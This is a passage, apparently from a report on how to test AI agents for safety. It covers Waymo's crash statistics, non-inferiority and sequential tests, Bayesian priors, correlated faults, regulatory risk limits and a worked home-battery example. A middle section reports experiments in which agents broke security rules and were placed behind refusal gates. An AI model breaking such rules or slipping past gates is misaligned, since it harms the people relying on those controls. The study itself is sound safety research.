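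At the time of the report, Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its total at the end of March was just over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026), so it was adding about 4 million miles a week. Waymo has passed the report's mileages for injuries, and its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. At the same pace, Waymo would need about 40 more years to reach 8.8 billion miles and more than 50 to reach 11 billion.

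Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but that doesn't show that its cars match the old death rate. The company doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries, and it says it has too few miles to test for a difference in deaths.

However, the figure of 11 billion miles assumes a modest improvement. If driverless cars prevented 80 percent of deaths, 580 million miles would probably be enough. Human drivers would cause about 6.3 deaths over that distance at the 2013 rate, so two or fewer would be good evidence of a lower rate. A fleet that was 80 percent safer would have about an 87 percent chance of causing two or fewer. Waymo could drive 580 million miles in about 18 months, so it may soon be possible to show that a very safe fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers, but not that a slightly safer fleet does.

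A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why Kalra and Paddock had assumed only 100 cars. The contributor calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The calculation is correct, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads would be ordinary deployment before anyone had the evidence. Kalra and Paddock recommended combining road tests with simulation and pilot studies, and writing regulations that officials could revise as results came in.

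### Testing whether an agent is no worse

When a trial has a comparison group, organisers can use a non-inferiority test. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the agent and the clinicians are equally good, and a small trial often fails to disprove this even when the agent is worse. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the agent is worse by at least a chosen margin. The agent passes only if the results make that implausible, so it usually fails when the trial is small.

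Suppose that clinicians and the agent both make errors in 2 percent of renewals, most of them harmless, and that the margin is one percentage point. The organisers accept a 2.5 percent chance of passing an agent that is a full point worse (the one-sided significance level), and want an 80 percent chance of passing one that is just as good. On the normal curve, these probabilities correspond to 1.96 and 0.842 standard errors. A standard error measures how far a result typically strays by chance. The number of renewals needed in each group is:

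n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 3,080

Suppose the agent makes 66 errors in 3,080 renewals and the clinicians make 60. The agent's error rate is 0.19 percentage points higher, and the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is 0.90 points. The agent passes because this is below one point. With 75 errors, the upper end would be about 1.2 points and the agent would fail.

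Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed, to about 12,300 per group, because the formula divides by the square of the margin. Rare harms require many more cases. With a baseline of 4 harmful renewals per 10,000 and a margin of 2 per 10,000, each group would need about 157,000 renewals. At 1,000 renewals a month, the agent's group alone would take about 13 years.

A better agent needs a smaller trial. If its true error rate were 1.5 percent, about 1,200 renewals per group would be enough. Kalra and Paddock similarly noted that a non-inferiority test of cars might need fewer miles if people expected the cars to be safer but would accept slightly worse performance.

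Organisers can also reduce the number of cases a trial needs by using old records as the baseline, but even millions of old prescriptions cannot make up for a small trial of the agent. If the clinicians' 2 percent were known exactly, the agent would still need about 1,540 renewals. Waymo found the same limit when it compared its cars with human drivers. Over 71.1 million miles, its cars were in 34 crashes in which an airbag went off, 71 percent below the human rate. The company recalculated the uncertainty in this comparison for human records of different sizes, and the uncertainty barely changed once the records covered more than 100 million miles.

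### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on the consequences of the extra errors. A margin of one percentage point would allow the agent to make 50 percent more errors than clinicians, or 10,000 more in a million renewals. That might be acceptable if the errors were misspelt addresses and the agent saved patients a week's wait, but not if they were wrong doses.

The margin must also preserve most of the benefit of the existing service. In the earlier example, the clinic harmed 7 patients per 10,000 and going without tablets harmed 20. A margin of 13 per 10,000 would therefore pass an agent that was no better than having no service.

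A loose margin can make a poor result sound good. Suppose the margin were three percentage points and each group had 3,080 renewals, with errors in 4 percent of the agent's and 2 percent of the clinicians'. The upper end of the confidence interval for the difference would be just under three points, so the developer could call the agent "non-inferior" even though it made twice as many errors. A series of trials can also lower the standard gradually if each new version's error rate only has to come within a point of the previous version's.

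In *AGENT-RISK*, a study of how to assess changes to agents, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that an organisation could choose a margin that favours approval. In eight of their 16 experiments, they fixed the margin and the analysis before starting.

Poor record-keeping can also help an agent pass. Suppose the true error rates are 3.5 percent for the agent and 2 percent for clinicians, a gap of 1.5 points. If reviewers miss half the errors in both groups, they will measure 1.75 and 1 percent, and the gap of 0.75 points will fall within a one-point margin. In an ordinary test, missed errors would make it harder for a developer to prove its agent better, but here they make it easier to claim that the agent is no worse. That claim also becomes easier to make if supervisors correct the agent's mistakes and nobody counts the corrections.

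### Checking the results early

Organisers need to look at results during a trial so that they can stop a dangerous agent as soon as possible. But if they also end the trial the first time the results look good, they are more likely to pass an agent wrongly. Suppose the agent is exactly one point worse than the clinicians, so that it should fail. A single test at the end would wrongly pass it 2.5 percent of the time. If the organisers run the same test at five evenly spaced times and stop at the first pass, the chance rises to about 7 percent, and with ten tests to almost 10 percent. This happens because the measured error rate varies by chance, and organisers who stop when it happens to be low never see the later results that would have corrected it.

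Sequential boundaries keep repeated checks from raising the chance of a wrong pass by requiring stronger evidence at each check. Under the Pocock method, a trial with five checks must beat the margin by 2.41 standard errors to pass at any one check, instead of 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires 4.56 standard errors at the first check, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and finally 2.04. Both keep the total chance of a wrong pass at 2.5 percent. The O'Brien–Fleming method is usually better for safety claims, because early results cover few patients and injuries have had little time to appear. It also increases the maximum trial size by only about 3 percent, compared with about 23 percent for Pocock.

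In another method, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, the organisers check the results after every case. Suppose they can accept serious errors in 1 percent of renewals but not in 3 percent. They keep a running score, adding 1.10 for each serious error (the natural logarithm of 3/1) and subtracting 0.02 for each correct renewal (the natural logarithm of 0.99/0.97). If they allow about a 5 percent chance of each kind of wrong decision, they stop the agent at a score of 2.94 and accept it at −2.94. Three serious errors in the first 20 renewals would stop the agent. An agent that made no serious errors would need 145 renewals to pass.

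Repeated checks for danger produce more false alarms, but a false alarm mostly wastes time and money. Organisers can therefore pause a trial on weak evidence of harm but still require strong evidence before they call the agent safe.

### Using evidence from before the trial

Unlike these calculations, Bayesian methods can take earlier tests into account. They start with a "prior", a set of probabilities for the possible harm rates, and update it with the trial's results. If every harm rate is equally likely under the prior, 250 renewals without harm give a 95 percent probability that the rate is below about 1.2 percent, the same figure as the rule of three.

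Suppose the agent had also handled 1,000 renewals in shadow mode, and reviewers thought none of them would have caused harm. If the organisers count those cases fully, the bound falls to 0.24 percent, even though the trial has only 250 patients. If they count each shadow case as one-fifth of a real one, the bound is about 0.67 percent, so it depends more on the weight they choose than on the trial's results.

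The main objections to optimistic priors are that the developer often supplies both the earlier evidence and the argument for counting it, and that shadow cases leave out how patients respond to the agent. A strong prior can also mask harm found in the trial. If the agent harmed three of 250 patients, the trial's own rate would be 1.2 percent, but combining it with 1,000 clean shadow cases at full weight would give an estimate of about 0.3 percent. Organisers should set the weight of the earlier evidence before the trial, also publish the result calculated without that evidence, and use a prior that loses influence when the trial contradicts it.

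Insurers face a similar problem when a driverless taxi company enters a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses it with credibility weighting, in which an insurer relies more on a company's past record the longer and more relevant that record is. The paper demonstrates the method using Waymo's published mileage.

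Simulation can supply evidence about events too rare to show up in a trial. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results support an initial expectation that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. But reconstructing human crashes cannot reveal crashes that only a machine would cause, and Waymo ran the study itself.

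### When one fault affects many cases

The rule of three assumes that each case is a separate chance to find a fault, but copies of one agent can all fail together. Suppose 100 clinics use the prescription agent for a total of 1,000 renewals a day. After 30 days without harm, they have 30,000 clean cases, and the rule of three puts the harm rate below 1 in 10,000. But if a faulty drug database update makes every renewal harmful on one day a year, the trial would have about a 92 percent chance of missing that day. Over a full year, the agent would harm patients in 1,000 of 365,000 renewals, or 27 per 10,000.

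For this kind of fault, the trial has 30 independent cases, one for each day, so it can only show that days with such a fault make up less than about 10 percent of the year. A longer trial would lower that limit, even with fewer renewals a day, but adding another 100 clinics in the same month would not.

Milder correlation also reduces the evidence a trial produces. Statisticians estimate the effective number of cases by dividing the actual number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. If each day's 1,000 renewals form a group with a correlation of only 0.01, the 30,000 cases provide as much evidence as about 2,700 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 to about 11 per 10,000.

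In a laboratory test by Zhao and colleagues, one copy of an agent took over work that another had begun. Both copies broke the rules in four times as many runs as they would have if their failures were independent.

### Near misses and Waymo's school-bus fault

Near misses are more common than injuries, so they provide evidence sooner. But they predict injuries only if the ratio between the two stays roughly constant. A software update could change that ratio by eliminating most scrapes in car parks without affecting a rare failure at high speed. Minor crashes are common, and in 41 percent of Waymo's reported crashes, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together for a related reason, which is that a system that caused deaths but few other serious injuries would look safe if Waymo counted serious injuries alone.

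Comparing near misses with human crash records is also risky. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. It warns that the incidents include near misses and software anomalies that no human driver would report to the police. The incidents also come from several places, while the miles come only from California.

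A serious fault may not show up in crash statistics, as Waymo's trouble with school buses shows. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, software that Waymo began releasing on 20 August 2025 could make a car stop and then drive on if it calculated that the car was blocking the bus. More than 3,000 vehicles used the software. Waymo received 12 citations in less than two months but reported no collisions.

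Waymo said that by 17 November it had fixed the problem of its robotaxis driving around stopped school buses. By 1 December it had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin, Texas, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Remote human help also failed in January 2026, as Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports. A car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

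In November 2026 the federal road-safety regulator began examining whether Waymo's fix for school bus safety violations had worked in 2,895 vehicles, because most of the violations had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A developer's announcement that it has fixed a fault is therefore weak evidence until someone has tested the updated version.

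### What an update does to earlier evidence

Waymo's injury figures combine many versions of its software because splitting the miles between versions would leave too few for each. This is reasonable for measuring the whole service's past effect on safety, but it provides less evidence about the version on the road today. If a trial of 1,250 clean renewals used five versions of the prescription agent for 250 renewals each, the upper bound would be 0.24 percent for all versions combined and 1.2 percent for the latest version alone.

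Zhao and colleagues tested how much of the old evidence an organisation can keep. They recorded 7,200 runs of an agent carrying out tasks on a test computer and counted any broken security rule as "harm". They then considered adding a gate that would refuse risky actions and let the agent try something else. They replay each recorded run up to the first action the gate would have refused. If the gate would have refused nothing, the old result still applies. Otherwise, the log has no record of how the agent would have responded to the refusal, so they restore the computer to its state at that moment and run the agent again.

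The researchers tried two gates and would approve one only if it kept harm to at most 25 percent of runs and the agent still completed enough tasks. From the log alone, the stricter gate's harm rate could have been from 10 to 45 percent and the other's from 24 to 35 percent, so they could not decide on either. The reruns gave estimates of 15.8 and 27.9 percent, close to the 16.5 and 28.8 percent in live runs on the test computer. The researchers approved the stricter gate and rejected the other, as they would have on the live results. With the log already available, this took about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions.

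A more detailed log let the researchers establish a much lower upper bound on the harm rate. For a gate that ended a run instead of letting the agent try again, they could show that the harm rate was below 6.4 percent if the log recorded when each harmful action happened. If it recorded only whether harm had occurred, they could show only that the rate was below 15.9 percent, because they could not tell whether the gate would have acted in time.

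The original model reproduced all 99 recorded runs, but the model that replaced it reproduced none, so the researchers would have needed to collect new runs from the beginning. Telling the agent about a gate also made it abandon more tasks than expected from the old logs.

These experiments used one family of models in closed test systems, and the harm rates were far higher than a clinic would accept. Measuring rare harm would take many more runs, and nobody can restore a patient to an earlier state. Still, a clinic could test a small change on old cases, such as a stricter rule on which renewals need a physician. If the developer replaced the language model, the clinic should treat the agent as new and have physicians approve its renewals in advance again.

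## Rules for tolerable risk in other hazardous activities

Several dangerous industries use absolute limits on risk, which set the highest probability or frequency of harm that a regulator will normally tolerate. GAMAB, the French railway rule, instead requires a new system to match the safety of an existing one. Regulators and engineers have derived absolute limits in different ways for workplaces, railways, drones and nuclear power stations. Nearly all of them cover only deaths.

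### Britain's three bands of risk

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, divides risks into three bands: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) puts the top of the tolerable band at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for a worker. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for the wider benefit of society. A risk below about 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for both groups.

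HSE first published the approach in 1988, for nuclear power stations. The upper limits reflect international agreements and come from the activities that are hardest to control. HSE justified the lower limit by comparing it with the risks of ordinary life. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying in any year is about 1 in 100, so an extra risk of 1 in a million a year increases that chance by one part in ten thousand.

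Even dangerous industries usually stay well below the upper limits. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,438 British construction workers died in work accidents. In an industry of 500,000 workers, that rate means about 23 deaths a year, whereas the upper limit of 1 in 1,000 would mean 500. A company that treats this limit as a target has therefore misunderstood it. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that such mistakes are widespread. HSE calls its figures guidelines, and according to the nuclear document, now hosted by the British nuclear regulator ONR, other industries need not use precisely the same limits.

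HSE has a separate limit for accidents that could kill many people at once. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. Suppose 10,000 people live near a chemical plant, and an accident that would kill 50 of them has a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. Each resident's average risk is 50/10,000 × 1/5,000, or 1 in a million a year, which is low enough to be broadly acceptable for an individual. But if the accident were any more likely, the plant would exceed the limit. The limit comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk from a group of industrial sites just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that it may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

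### As low as reasonably practicable

Even when a risk is below the upper limit, British law requires employers to reduce it to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the aim that PAS 1881 sets for road trials. The test comes from the 1949 court case *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, and HSE bases its guidance for inspectors on court decisions. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

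In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. Suppose a machine guard lasts ten years and cuts the yearly risk of death for each of 50 workers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. On average it would prevent 50 × 10 × (0.0001 − 0.00002) = 0.04 deaths, worth £40,000, ignoring injuries and discounting. The employer should clearly fit the guard if it costs £30,000 and could refuse if it costs £4 million. At £100,000 the answer is less clear, because HSE requires a bias towards safety but sets no fixed ratio of cost to benefit. The employer's ability to pay doesn't affect the decision in any of these cases.

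HSE usually starts from good practice and turns to calculations only when good practice is missing or inadequate. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the employer must fit one even if people use the machine for only a few minutes. HSE also assesses the risk to a hypothetical worker with a fixed pattern of exposure, so an employer can't make a dangerous job look safe by replacing the workers every month.

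The British government is reconsidering how regulators apply these rules. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) criticised an overly conservative culture in nuclear regulation and recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define what risk is tolerable. In March 2026, ministers promised an independent panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the framework, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026). Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the panel was due to finish by June 2026 and that the government will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. That definition could settle cases like the £100,000 guard.

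### A small addition to the lowest death rate

Minimum endogenous mortality, a rule from German railway engineering, lets a new technical system add only a small fraction to the death rate of the age group least likely to die, usually schoolchildren. Engineers usually take that rate to be 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year and allow an extra 5 percent, assuming that one person may encounter up to 20 such systems. The limit for each system is then 1 death per 100,000 people a year.

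A limit based on current death rates can differ from the usual limit of 10 per million. HSE's figures for the UK in 1999 show 145 deaths per million boys aged 5 to 14 and 115 per million girls. The average is about 130, and 5 percent of that is 6.5 per million, about a third lower than the usual limit.

The rule sets a numerical limit even for a system with no predecessor, but the limit depends heavily on the assumption that there will be 20 systems. Twenty systems that each add 5 percent would double a child's risk of death, and a hundred would multiply it by six even if each one complied.

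Railway companies often don't need a numerical limit on risk. Van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough?*, explains that the EU's mandatory method for assessing changes to railways lets companies rely on codes of practice, comparison with a similar system or an explicit estimate of the risk. Only the last needs a numerical limit. Van Veen notes that the method assumes the existing railway is safe.

### The target for drones

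European regulators use the specific operations risk assessment (SORA) for drone flights that fall between the low-risk "open" category and the "certified" category. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target of fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. For mid-air collisions, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots are mainly responsible for avoiding other aircraft, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers separate the aircraft. EASA chose these figures so that drones would be no more dangerous to outsiders than crewed aircraft.

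An operator can turn the target into a permitted rate of losing control. If one loss of control in 100 would kill someone on the ground, the drone must lose control less than once per 10,000 flight hours, because 1/10,000 × 1/100 is one in a million. Over an area with ten times as many people, the permitted rate falls to about one per 100,000 hours. SORA makes this adjustment using classes of ground risk. According to *SORA risk assessment*, from Finland's transport agency Traficom, a safeguard that reduces the risk by about 90 percent lowers the class by one. A parachute that prevented nine in ten deaths would bring the permitted rate back to one per 10,000 hours.

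SORA has six levels of required evidence. The operator must show that it meets up to 17 safety objectives, in areas such as design, maintenance and training, but doesn't have to measure the drone's failure rate directly.

A limit per flight hour doesn't cap total deaths. Suppose a delivery fleet flies a million hours a year over a town of 100,000 people and kills one of them a year, the most the target allows. Each resident's average risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times HSE's broadly acceptable level. If the fleet flew ten times as much, the risk would reach HSE's upper limit for the public, even though no single flight would be more dangerous.

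### The American nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the risk from a nuclear power station to a small share of the risks its neighbours already face. Under goals set out in a 1986 policy statement, an average person living nearby should have a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no higher than 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no higher than 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. The policy statement is not a regulation, but it has influenced decisions such as whether to require improvements to existing plants.

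HSE's British figures for 1999 illustrate these limits. The yearly risk of death from accidents and other external causes was 1 in 4,064, so a limit of 0.1 percent of that risk is about 1 in 4 million. The yearly risk of death from cancer was 1 in 387, so the limit is 1 in 387,000.

These goals took decades to agree on. Congress required "adequate protection" from nuclear accidents in 1954 but did not define it. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, reports that the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed in 1967 to link the acceptable frequency of an accident to the amount of radioactive iodine it would release. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety drafted a trial set of limits. The NRC later settled on 0.1 percent, though many industry commenters preferred 1 percent.

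In its 1980 trial limits, the committee compared nuclear power with coal. Pollution from a coal-fired plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, the committee proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than 2. It also gave large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that caused 100 early deaths would count as 251 deaths, compared with a total of 100 for 100 accidents that caused one early death each.

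The table puts the limits on yearly risk into the same unit.

| Limit | Deaths per million people a year |
|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for workers | 1,000 |
| HSE's upper limit for the public | 100 |
| Minimum endogenous mortality, usual figure | 10 |
| NRC's cancer goal, with British death rates | 2.6 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 |
| NRC's goal for prompt deaths, with British death rates | 0.25 |

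The highest figure is 4,000 times the lowest, partly because HSE's upper limits mark what is normally forbidden, while the NRC's goals describe what regulators want to achieve. The NRC's goal for prompt deaths also applies to an average neighbour, so some people could face a higher risk. HSE instead assesses the risk to hypothetical people with high exposure, such as a child who never leaves the house nearest to a nuclear plant.

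### From a limit to a permitted failure rate

Engineers have to convert a limit on deaths into a permitted failure rate for each part of a system. Suppose a warehouse robot is allowed to add at most 1 in 100,000 to a worker's yearly risk of death, and the worker spends 2,000 hours a year near it. The limit on added risk per hour is 0.00001/2,000, or 5 in a billion. If one dangerous failure in 20 would kill the worker, the robot can have at most one dangerous failure per 10 million hours.

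If a failure in any one part is enough to cause an accident, the failure rates of the parts add up. The engineers might therefore allow 4 failures per 100 million hours for the software, 3 for the sensors and 2 for the brakes, and keep 1 in reserve. The European railway standard EN 50126-2 (Slovenian edition, SIST 2018) includes methods for dividing safety requirements among subsystems in this way.

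A second brake can allow a robot to meet a strict limit. If each brake fails once per 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1 percent of failures disable both brakes, the robot will lose both about once per 10 million hours, which is enough to reach the limit.

Airliner designers use similar arithmetic. Historically, about one serious accident happened per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed one serious accident from system failures per 10 million hours, assumed that about 100 different failures could cause one, and allowed each of those failures once per billion hours. For drones at SORA's highest level, EASA proposed a limit of one catastrophic failure per 100 million hours. Several commenters called EASA's limits arbitrary and too cautious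 compared with crewed aviation, but EASA replied that the limits were consistent with SORA's targets.

Tests can rarely confirm such low rates. Under the rule of three, the robot's software would have to run for 75 million hours without a dangerous failure to show that it met its limit of 4 per 100 million hours. Engineers instead assign the software a "safety integrity level", which determines how strictly they must specify, develop and check it. This approach is difficult to apply to a language model because most of its behaviour comes from training, not a written specification.

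### Two ways to find out what people accept

Limits such as 1 in 10,000 depend on a judgement about what risks people will accept. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from people's behaviour, an approach known as revealed preferences. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with economic benefits for activities such as driving, flying and hunting. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times higher when they choose an activity than when others impose it on them. He also found that the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk.

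Starr's method assumes that the risks people live with are the ones they would choose. But a worker may take a dangerous job because there is no other, and people who breathe polluted air may not know how harmful it is.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, bicycles and prescription antibiotics. Asking people directly in this way is known as the expressed preferences approach. The participants thought most of the current risks were too high, which casts doubt on Starr's assumption. They would accept more risk from activities with greater benefits, as Starr had found, but their tolerance also depended on other qualities of the risk, such as whether it was voluntary, familiar or dreaded.

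A later study by the same researchers suggested that Starr's view of involuntary risks might need revising, according to *Facts and Fears* (2009), a blog summary. Many involuntary risks are also dreaded or could kill many people at once, so people may be objecting to something other than the lack of choice. The 1978 survey also covered only one civic group, and its members didn't have to pay for the extra safety they asked for.

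HSE's rules reflect some of these preferences, but only mildly. Its upper limit on risk is 10 times stricter for the public than for workers, while Starr's factor was 1,000. HSE also doubled the value of preventing a death from cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid dying that way.

### How well these rules fit AI agents

The rules fit best when an agent controls a machine that could kill someone. An agent that flies a delivery drone can meet or miss SORA's target just as a human pilot can. But an office agent that never endangers anyone's life would meet every limit in the table, even if it emptied customers' bank accounts.

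EASA counts deaths because they are clearly defined and almost always reported. SORA excludes privacy, and EASA leaves national authorities to consider harms such as financial loss. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee discussed the loss of farmland and water supplies but proposed no limits because it lacked a sound basis for specific numbers.

The committee did propose a rule for spending on economic damage, which could suit agents that handle money. Operators would have to spend up to twice the loss they expected to prevent. If a payment agent's mistakes would cost customers £100,000 a year, the company would have to buy a safeguard that prevented all of them if it cost no more than £200,000 a year. This rule does not cap the remaining losses, and it is hard to apply to privacy because there is no agreed price for a leaked medical record.

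Failure rates are also harder to estimate for agents than for valves or motors, which engineers can study in large numbers. Even nuclear engineers have had trouble estimating them for whole plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group, reports that the owner of two Tennessee plants with the same design first calculated that one was about 13 times more likely to have an accident than the other, and later that it was only twice as likely. An agent's failure rate depends on what users ask of it and can change with a software update. Attackers make the problem worse because they will reuse any trick that works. The NRC's committee had a similar difficulty with sabotage, which was one reason it doubted that anyone could confidently show a rate of severe reactor accidents far below 1 in 10,000 a year.

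When the probability of an event is highly uncertain, HSE assumes it will happen and concentrates on the consequences. For a coding agent with access to a hospital's servers, this would mean assuming the agent will one day delete the appointment records and checking whether staff could restore them. HSE has also limited workers' exposure to many hazardous substances because it could not work out how likely a given exposure was to make them ill. A cap on the number of records an agent may read would work the same way.

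Small harms spread across many people are the hardest to fit into these rules. If a booking agent wastes five minutes for each of a million patients, the patients lose about 83,000 hours in total, but none of them loses enough to reach a per-person limit. HSE recognises that small individual risks can add up to a total that society won't accept, but its numerical limit on total harm covers only accidents that kill many people. A broader limit would need weights for adding up lost time, money and privacy. HSE found no generally agreed weights even for different kinds of death, such as a child's and an elderly person's.

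## Setting a risk limit when no reference practice exists

Organisers who have no existing practice to compare an agent with can start from the limits that regulators set for workplaces, drones and nuclear plants. They still have to choose a limit for their own trial and find out whether the trial can stay within it. They should first check whether they can build a comparison from other evidence, because they often can.

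### When a comparison is really missing

Sometimes no person does the agent's task, such as rereading every patient's record each night and adjusting doses. In other cases people do the task, but so slowly or on such a small scale that their record is little help in estimating the agent's risks. For example, an electrician might disconnect one home by mistake, while an agent could disconnect 2,000 in the same second.

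A new product may perform a task that people already do. An agent that negotiates refunds by text message may be the first of its kind, but call-centre staff already negotiate refunds, and their mistakes provide a baseline. A reference practice can also exist without records of the harm it causes. A clinic that has never counted its harmful prescription renewals can count them for a few months before the trial starts.

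Organisers can sometimes build a baseline from error rates for parts of the task. Pharmacists already review patients' medicines, and specialist nurses adjust some doses. If pharmacists make a harmful mistake in 3 of 10,000 reviews and nurses in 5 of 10,000 dose decisions, a service that did both in each review would make about 8 per 10,000 reviews.

The comparison depends on whether mistakes are counted per review or per patient per year. With four appointments a year, that service would make 4 × 8 = 32 harmful mistakes per 10,000 patients a year. An agent with the same error rate that reviewed every patient every night would make 365 × 8 = 2,920. To be as safe for patients over a year, the agent could make only about one harmful mistake per 114,000 reviews.

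A baseline built this way also omits harm that arises only when the parts operate together. For example, an agent that raises a dose on Monday may see no effect by Tuesday and raise it again. A clinician who sees the patient every three months can't make that mistake, so it doesn't appear in records of human practice.

### An agent that controls 2,000 home batteries

In this invented example, an electricity company wants an agent to control the batteries in 2,000 homes for 90 days. Every few seconds, the agent decides whether each home draws power from the grid or runs on its battery. If it disconnects a home from the grid while its battery is empty, the home loses power. To keep the arithmetic simple, each home has one participant.

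The organisers begin by listing the possible harms. A wrongful cut-off could stop a breathing machine or leave someone in the dark on the stairs. Overcharging could start a fire, and data on electricity use could show a burglar when the house is empty. Each harm needs its own limit or a share of a common one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a limit should be stricter if it covers fewer hazards. American rocket-launch rules, for example, used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, and now allow 100 in a million for all three together. The calculations below cover only cut-offs.

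Next, the organisers work out the worst outcome without asking how likely it is. One faulty command could cut off all 2,000 homes. If one cut-off in 1,000 causes death or another serious harm, that command would seriously harm two people on average.

The organisers then choose a limit for each participant, in this case a one in a million chance of serious harm over the whole trial. For 2,000 participants, the expected number of serious harms is 0.002, so there is about a 1 in 500 chance that the trial seriously harms anyone. Since a shared fault could hurt several people at once, they also need to limit how many homes one fault can affect.

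To convert the limit into a permitted failure rate, they divide 0.002 by the 1 in 1,000 chance that a cut-off causes serious harm, which gives two wrongful cut-offs in the whole trial. The trial has 2,000 × 90 = 180,000 home-days, so the permitted rate is one wrongful cut-off per 90,000 home-days.

The organisers must then check whether the trial could demonstrate that rate. By the rule of three, this would take 3 × 90,000 = 270,000 home-days without a cut-off, and the trial has only 180,000. Running it for 135 days would provide enough, but participants would face the risk for longer, and the organisers could still confirm the rate only after participants had been exposed to it.

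Faults that hit all the homes together are much harder to rule out. If they caused every cut-off, the chance of such a fault during the 90 days would have to be at most 1 in 1,000. Demonstrating that would take 270,000 days of testing, or about 740 years, however many homes took part.

### Reducing the possible harm

The trial cannot prove that the agent is reliable enough, so the company has to make cut-offs less dangerous. It could exclude homes with medical equipment. If nine-tenths of the serious harm would happen in those homes, excluding them would lower the chance that a cut-off causes serious harm to 1 in 10,000. The company could also install switching equipment that will not disconnect more than 20 homes until an engineer has checked them.

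The table treats separate and shared faults as if each type used up the whole limit, and assumes the company replaces any home it excludes.

| Safeguards | Separate cut-offs permitted in the trial | Home-days without a cut-off needed | Permitted chance or number of shared faults in the trial | Time without a shared fault needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 270,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 740 years |
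| No homes with medical equipment | 20 | 27,000 | 1 in 100 | 74 years |
| The same, and at most 20 homes per fault | 20 | 27,000 | 1 fault | 9 months |

With both safeguards, the trial could show within two weeks that separate cut-offs occur no more often than permitted. It still could not show this for shared faults, so the company might add a relay in each home that reconnects it to the grid when the power fails. A relay is far easier to test than an agent. The company could test it in a workshop before anyone takes part, and if it works 300 times in a row, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 percent on its failure rate.

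People who depend on medical equipment miss any savings on their bills if the trial excludes their homes, and the company would need a separate case for including them later.

### Choosing the number

The example's limit of one in a million needs a justification. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord-Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to approach limits for studies that deliberately infect volunteers. Researchers can compare the risk with risks that society already permits, ask the affected community, or set no fixed limit and require the benefits to justify the risk.

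The first approach depends heavily on the chosen comparison. The table converts some of the figures that Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues cite into deaths per million.

| Activity | Deaths per million | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car ride | Up to 3.3 | Ride |
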